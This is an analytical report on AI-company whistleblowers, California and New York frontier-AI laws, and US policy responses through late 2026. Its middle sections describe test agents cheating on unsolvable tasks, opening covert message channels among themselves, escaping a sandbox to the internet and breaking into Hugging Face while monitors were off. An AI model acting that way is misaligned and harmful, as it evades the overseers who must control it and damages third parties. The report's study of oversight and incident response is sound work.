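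One witness, William Saunders, had signed the June letter after three years at OpenAI. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company's newest model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and that OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigorous testing. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, a forecast that nobody could check.

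An inspector could have checked the claim about security using the company's access records, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked Galatis's claim at Millstone. But no agency was responsible for inspecting AI companies' security, and no rule set a standard for OpenAI to meet. The powerful people who received this specific warning therefore had no regulator to pass it to.

Having a regulator to warn did not guarantee change either. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing graphic and violent content alongside images of children. Anyone could test his claim by typing in a request. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly continued to market the product without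 significant changes.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California came closest to giving officials real power over frontier AI. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have sued to enforce this. Whistleblowers would have been protected too.

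AI companies opposed SB 1047 almost unanimously, although xAI and Anthropic eventually backed it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some that were lobbying against the bill, publicly urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, but in the same message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The employees had made a single request, that Newsom sign the bill, so his veto is the clearest failure of an insider warning in the period. Their request was also the only time a large group of insiders asked for something close to stop authority.

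Newsom then appointed a group of experts to advise him on frontier AI. The group's draft report included a section on the importance of protecting whistleblowers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes.

### Departures in early 2026

The warnings continued and became more varied. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither gave officials a test result or evidence of a broken rule to examine.

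In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Stuart Sneed's case at Prudhoe Bay was similarly unclear until BP's investigators interviewed his colleagues and found that most respected him.

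The only traceable effect of these departures was on debate, where campaigners now cite the dismissal as a reason to strengthen the law.

### Three state laws

By then, however, California and New York had passed binding laws on frontier AI. Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois became the third state with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, days before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Legislators imposed these rules without waiting for a disaster caused by a frontier model, which is the strongest evidence in the period against the idea that governments act only after harm.

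Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain how SB 53 works. It applies to developers who have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties:

- They must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and work with outsiders. Once published, the framework binds them.
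- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. These include a death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the controls on it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

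New York's law is similar but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours and requires more detailed frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it had changed little by mid-2026.

Under SB 53, staff who assess or manage risk may report a "specific and substantial" danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, even if the company has broken no law. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on the company's response to their report.

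"Catastrophe" is defined narrowly here as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft required more than 100 casualties. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on that draft, gave the example of a model that could guide a terrorist in making conventional explosives. An employee who reported such a model would probably have had no protection, because the draft covered only dangers from four listed sources, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

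The second level comes from an older state law that protects any employee in California who reports a legal violation. Before SB 53, a researcher who saw the company skip a promised safety test had no violation to report, because the promise was voluntary. SB 53 made the company's framework binding, so skipping the test now breaks the law, and any employee who reports it is protected. AI insiders therefore have some of what helped George Galatis at Millstone and Erika Cheung at Theranos: a written rule and a record to compare it with. But each company writes its own framework, and few actions would clearly violate a vague one.

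General employment law in other states can be broader. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and sets no minimum number of deaths. New York's general law also covers more than reports of illegal acts.

### How much credit belongs to the insiders

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before Leike resigned or Vox published the exit agreements, so the idea of binding safety duties for frontier developers did not come from that year's whistleblowers. He and Newsom promoted SB 53 as following the recommendations of the governor's expert group. According to Transformer, voters are overwhelmingly sceptical of AI and favour regulating it, which gave legislators another reason to act. Harm from chatbots seems to have influenced these laws less. California passed a separate law on companion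 chatbots in 2025, after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, and SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes deaths that happen one at a time, as these did.

The insiders' influence is easier to see in the rules on whistleblowing. In January 2025 New Jersey's Assembly passed a non-binding resolution urging AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns. Its drafters had evidently read the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, since the resolution uses nearly the same words to describe employees as "among the few individuals capable of holding the companies accountable". Bullock and Arnold, who favour such protections, say the dispute over exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that new legislation was necessary. They see the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Grassley introduced in 2025, as a result of that dispute.

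Grassley had criticised restrictive confidentiality agreements for more than a decade before he wrote to Altman. In Kingdon's terms, he was a policy entrepreneur with a solution ready, and OpenAI's employees supplied a new problem that it fitted. Sayidali and colleagues observe that earlier whistleblower laws in finance followed disasters, one after Enron collapsed and another after the 2008 crisis. In AI, at least in the states, the revelation that a company was silencing its staff was enough to start the legislative process without any comparable loss.

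Without the insiders' warnings, California would probably still have passed some law on frontier AI by the end of 2025, because the main proposal predated them and the experts supported it. The law's whistleblower clauses might have been weaker or missing. If so, the 2024 warnings triggered those clauses and were a minor cause of the rest of the law. Few private conversations between staff and legislators are on record, and more evidence of them could change this estimate.

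### What the laws left out

The companies' attitude also helps explain why SB 53 passed after SB 1047 failed. SB 53 imposed fewer liabilities, no individual AI company openly opposed it, and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". To get that support, the state gave up some of what the signatories and Saunders had requested.

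| What insiders asked for in 2024 | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| **No agreements that forbid criticism about risk** | A ban on contracts that stop risk staff from telling the authorities; no protection for public criticism |
| **An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body** | An anonymous route inside large companies, and protected reports to the attorney general |
| **Freedom to go public if other routes fail** | None |
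| **Testing by outsiders before and after release** | A duty to describe any work with outsiders, but not to hire them |
| **An independent oversight organisation** | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not license models |

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was preparing to do so late in 2025. OpenAI routed whistleblowing complaints through its legal department, which would also have to defend the company against them.

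The largest omission in SB 53 is that it gives no official the power to hold back a model while someone checks whether it is safe. After a violation, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the law's "large" category and far less for OpenAI. By mid-2026, employees' warnings had led to letters, a hearing, new exit papers and parts of at least one binding law, but none had led an official to halt a training run or a release.

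Italy's data protection authority had shown that such an order was possible when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. It acted over the handling of personal data, under a privacy law that predated ChatGPT, and left it to OpenAI to show that it complied.

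## The warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Months earlier, two employees had warned OpenAI executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Their emails are the closest known counterpart in AI to Roger Boisjoly's memorandum about the shuttle's seals because, like him, the employees told people with power about a weakness that later contributed to an incident.

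### How the agents got out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it would know what safeguards they needed. It switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers, to contain them. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code as proof.

Some of these tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found an unintended way to leave messages for one another and a way onto the internet, where they searched for answers. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

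Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI.

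Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July, after a security alert, and told the public on 21 July.

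### Signs from May onwards

The agents had been getting round their restrictions for two months by then. Most of what OpenAI's staff had seen became public only after the breach.

| What happened | When it happened (2026) | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Two employees email executives about poor monitoring** | "Months before" the breach | 29 September |
| **Agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts and probe the site** | 13 May | Partly on 26 August; more in September or later |
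| **An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message system, and agents reaching the internet** | Late May | 26 August |
| **Security staff trace an alert to the tests and let them continue** | 27 June | 26 August |
| **The agents' activity crashes an internal system; staff repair it and resume the tests** | 4–7 July | By 26 August |
| **Agents break into Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |

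Metz and Stone reported in Bloomberg that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. A team inside the company had certainly seen it, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know that the agents had a message system or understand why it mattered. The company has not said whether the team told anyone, so it is unclear whether an insider warning failed or was never given.

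The alert on 27 June went further. According to the technical report, responders worked out that agents in the tests were exchanging messages and using an internal system to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the tests could continue. Muncaster (2026) writes in *OpenAI* that the incident response team in July was unaware of the message system, but some of the company's responders had identified it eight days before the July incident began. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counts this alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

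After the crash, staff took the damaged system offline, removed the login details the agents had shared and closed the gaps they knew about. They restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

Different people at OpenAI each had some of the relevant information, as in Turner's incubation period, and normalization of deviance may also have contributed. OpenAI says that cheating on tests is common in all current frontier models and mostly consists of simple shortcuts, so an agent looking for a way round its restrictions may have seemed ordinary. OpenAI has published too little about what the staff on call were thinking to confirm this.

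Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the earliest probing of Hugging Face. He discovered that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers on 13 May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, reported his findings. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched OpenAI's agents, though the researchers saw no evidence that the agents had broken in that time.

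OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event. Its August report described an agent using a leaked credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing went further. Wiedermann-Moeller thought that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that its other tests were unsafe, because the May agents were working on different tasks from the July ones.

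### The two employees' emails

The New York Times revealed the emails on 29 September 2026, in an article that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The Indian news site DT Next carried a fuller version. The two employees wrote that they worried OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

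Reporters saw the messages, but the Times did not print them in full or name the people who wrote and received them. It dated them only to "months before" the agents went rogue. If that means at least two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the employees wrote them by mid-May, before the OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. In that case, they were pointing out a gap in the company's precautions, probably without knowing that agents were about to get through it.

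Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. The Times reported no denial of the exchange.

Two employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns about the tests for months, and that the company had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Outside researchers described similar treatment. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way to break into its systems, and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Such cases suggest that OpenAI found security complaints unwelcome, but they concern ordinary flaws that a human hacker could use, so they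 don't show that the employees were right about the tests.

The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want other evidence. Some came from OpenAI itself, which had written a month earlier that its main monitoring system was not running on the tests that led to the breach.

### Would monitoring have prevented the breach?

That system reads a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flags dangerous plans. Before July, OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. In August the company estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI later replayed the events with new monitors, which flagged the breach more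 than 30 hours before it happened.

The employees had therefore identified a real gap, and filling it might have prevented the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after the breach, using what it had learned about how the agents behaved. A version installed in May would have been built without that knowledge and could have missed some of the signs.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The one on 27 June reached people who understood a good part of what was happening, and they let the tests continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Robert Lund felt before Challenger's launch that it fell on those who wanted to stop.

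OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". The blog post comes closer to admitting a mistake. Both documents mention hindsight, and hindsight bias is a reason for caution here, since the staff on call in June did not know that the agents would attack another company. But they did know that agents had already got round controls meant to keep them apart, so they had more evidence than a forecast.

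### How close the parallel with Challenger is

Boisjoly's memorandum was much more specific than the emails, since it concerned one joint and one kind of failure. As far as the Times described them, the emails mentioned a missing precaution but no particular model, failure or victim. A safety researcher at almost any AI company could probably complain about too little monitoring at almost any time, so such a complaint is weak evidence that an incident is coming. But the emails did point to a practical remedy, and OpenAI adopted a similar one after the breach. It now requires its monitors on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

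Later accounts could easily exaggerate the emails, as they did Boisjoly's memorandum. Nothing in the published account shows that the two employees predicted an escape or asked the company to stop the tests.

Both warnings went to senior people, and Boisjoly's had more effect at first. Thiokol at least set up a task force, whereas the OpenAI employees say they got nothing. Other staff told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The Times did not say which executives answered the emails, so it is unclear whether the warning stopped below the top of the company, as the Thiokol engineers' objections stopped below the top of NASA.

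The executives' answer suggests pressure to meet a release date, much like the pressure to launch Challenger on schedule. But according to OpenAI, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that it never intended to release, so a deadline does not easily explain why the company left that model's tests unmonitored. The executives may have been thinking of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the breach, or of other models. Without the emails, nobody outside the company can tell which tests the two employees meant.

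The two cases differed most in how they were investigated. The Rogers Commission could question both NASA and Thiokol, and it learned of the engineers' objections within two weeks of the accident. OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee, as it announced in July (OpenAI, 2026). A newspaper revealed the emails ten weeks after the company admitted its part in the breach. Members of Congress later complained in a letter that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered their earlier questions.

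Wijk and colleagues were more independent, since their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, but their task was narrow. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation, so they could not investigate who had warned whom. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

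An inquiry with the power to demand documents could have demanded the full exchange, including anything in the executives' favor. They may have had reasons to think the sandbox was enough. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The public has only a journalist's summary of both sides, whereas after the Challenger disaster it could read Boisjoly's memorandum alongside the arguments against him.

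Part of the reason is that nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. NASA could not keep its inquiry internal after seven people died on live television. The main victim of the breach was another technology company, whose chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

We also don't know how many similar warnings at OpenAI came to nothing. In one earlier example, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo after a hacker got into the company's internal messages. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). Like William Saunders in his Senate testimony, he was worried about people stealing from OpenAI. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's own models broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The two men's warnings also concerned security, but that alone doesn't make them predictions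 of the breach.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, the Times reported. No comparable emails from those companies have come to light. Their employees may have given warnings that nobody has leaked, or they may not have given any. Without knowing which, we can't tell from the two emails whether a complaint about monitoring is a sign of unusual danger or normal at an AI company.

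By the time the emails became public, OpenAI was responding differently to its staff. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The researchers had much stronger evidence than the two employees had in the spring. Agents had broken into another company, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet.

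## AI insiders and official action from July to December 2026

No official had ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the months after the Hugging Face breach, far more AI company employees spoke out than ever before, and politicians responded with letters, hearings and bills. But by the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, and the main agreement between the White House and the companies was voluntary.

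| When (2026) | Insiders and companies | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| **June** | – | The White House asks to see new models early and briefly restricts two of Anthropic's; two House members publish a draft AI law |
| **21–28 July** | OpenAI admits its part in the breach; AI company staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and a "kill switch" bill |
| **8–12 September** | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; its chief executive calls for slower development | Senators write to OpenAI and negotiate a bill |
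| **16–29 September** | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Two bills fail to get fast-track approval in the Senate; talks on another stall; the White House and six companies sign an accord |
| **Early October** | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | The New York City Council hears from former insiders |
| **29 October to 3 November** | – | Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI; Democrats win both houses of Congress |
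| **24–30 November** | Axios reports staff fears about unreleased models; Anthropic announces a training delay | Senators call for action |

All of these warnings came after the breach, so the dates alone can't show what the warnings added to the breach's effect on official action. Two federal bills help with this because their sponsors had drafted them before the breach.

### What officials were doing before the breach

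The Trump administration had already become much more active in June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the president signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The administration also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both from the public. Officials lifted these controls at the end of the month. They also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6.

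Forcing a company to withdraw a model is close to ordering it to stop, and federal officials don't appear to have gone that far again that year. Lau, Frame and Lennett don't connect these steps with a whistleblower or an accident. Officials were probably responding to what the new models could do.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June. They later divided it into separate bills so that each could go to a single committee, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. They would very likely have introduced it even without the breach, though the timing makes it look like a response.

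The act would make frontier developers plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). California's SB 53 gives no official this power. Lau, Frame and Lennett's summary of the June draft lists audits, incident reports and fines but doesn't mention a power to suspend work. The summary is short and the draft is very long, so the omission is weak evidence that the sponsors added the power after the breach.

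### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to control how fast companies develop AI. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher, later said that she and 1,385 others had signed. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies. The employees' public appeals of 2024 had far fewer signatories.

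The signatories work with similar models and read much of the same research, so their 1,386 signatures are far from independent evidence. But a politician can't easily dismiss that many people as a few employees with a grudge. It's hard to know why the other nine in ten didn't sign, since some of them may never have seen the letter.

The letter doesn't seem to have led to any official action in the weeks that followed. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress, and the next burst of activity there came six weeks later, after a resignation. The letter may have had more influence inside the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The title shares a phrase with the letter, which suggests that he had noticed it, though not that it changed his mind.

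### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026).

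Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him under their own names, whereas the OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* while still at the company had stayed anonymous. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that current models posed relatively little risk, but that he worried about future systems able to improve themselves. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher, wrote that people inside AI companies tended to worry more as they became more senior.

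Coxon gave officials a forecast, but no test result or broken rule that they could check. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress still called for action. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. No official action can be traced to Mrinank Sharma's public warning when he left the same company in February. The breach happened between the two resignations, so the stronger reaction to the second fits the idea that an incident makes people take insiders more seriously. But Coxon also had public support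 from senior colleagues, and an election was two months away, so two resignations aren't enough to tell which of these caused the difference.

The formal inquiries that week were about the incidents. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that its agents had tried to evade safeguards more widely. Other members of Congress had sent OpenAI similar requests in the weeks before, so the two senators might well have written without Coxon. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, in which case neither the breach nor Coxon triggered it.

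California also enacted a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The legislature must have passed the bill before Coxon posted anything.

### Did Coxon produce a Senate bill?

A popular account, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), credits Coxon with much more. It claims that his resignation brought three senators, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, together on one bill after years of failed efforts.

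The three had started working on a bill before Coxon resigned. Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to CNA. The bill revised one that he and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Coxon may have made them hurry. Two days after he resigned, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week.

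US senators were discussing requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. The proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for proof and send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, and barring states from enforcing some of their own AI safety laws.

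Their agreement soon weakened. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), published the day after Gold's first report, describes a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stopped, and Cruz and Klobuchar said no committee would act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). It was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bill before then. Coxon therefore didn't trigger this bill, and any momentum he gave it lasted less than three weeks.

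President Trump had also made the effort look less worthwhile. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules because existing law was adequate.

### Two attempts at a fast track

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent if no senator objects. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill this way on 16 September that would require developers to install a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that the requirement might cover ordinary software such as medical tools, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the danger, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

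Later that month Senator Charles Grassley tried to fast-track his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he had introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

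Grassley's bill is a useful test because it would require so little of the companies. It wouldn't delay any model or force a company to disclose anything. Insiders had wanted such protection since 2024, and the bill had supporters in both parties, but it did not become law in the fourteen months before the breach. After the breach and Coxon's resignation, Grassley made a serious attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, which failed. The incident and the warnings together were enough to revive the proposal but not to enact it. However, a single objection can block unanimous consent even when most senators would support a bill, and Grassley may yet get it through by an ordinary vote.

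### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to adopt internal controls and use outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes it as a promise to "self-police". The accord ranks well below a binding rule on the scale of responses set out earlier.

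*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the White House had been discussing voluntary standards with the companies since at least 1 July. It would probably have reached some agreement with them even without the breach. But the breach, Coxon and the chief executives all helped give Trump a political reason to show that he was doing something about a danger he had called a hoax two weeks earlier.

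The clearest influence on the accord's content came from an executive, Amodei. In his September essay he had proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who can see almost everything that employees see. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord recommended similar steps. He had also wanted governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. The staff letter had asked the government to control the pace, which a voluntary accord on auditing doesn't do.

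### Former insiders in New York

The New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October to consider a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. Coxon testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared under subpoena, a power the council rarely uses (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

Kokotajlo argued that companies are bad at noticing when a model's goals have gone wrong, and used the Hugging Face breach as evidence. He said that OpenAI's agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests before the breach, and that the company took days to find out what they had done. He had no such example in his 2024 warnings. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". An inspector with access to a company's records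 could check this claim, unlike his prediction about extinction.

Turner had warned inside Google against its contract with the Pentagon because, he said, it placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, but by Turner's account Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating his proposals.

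The former employees clearly shaped what the council heard, but they may not have caused the hearing, since Menin already had bills for the council to consider. A city council also has far less power over these companies than Congress does.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they violated its policies on sensitive information. It later said there had been "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described publicly, but gave no details. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

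The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the breach. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

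OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. According to Constantin, it found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the breach. A company can reasonably object to staff discussing confidential work in disappearing messages. But OpenAI had invited Greenblatt in, and Korbak's job was to talk to the investigators. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone else. Nobody outside the company can determine what happened without the investigation's findings.

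The dismissals could discourage warnings whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know which messages Korbak was dismissed over can't tell which ones are safe to send. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but the assessors will also depend on staff who feel free to answer their questions.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. The incidents had prompted the leading signatory's earlier correspondence with the company, and they also prompted the part of this letter about the pause. The part about whistleblowers was a response to the dismissals. The signatories belonged to the minority party, so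 they couldn't force OpenAI to comply.

### The elections and the Axios report

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, whereas the people who wrote the October letter could only make requests. Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.

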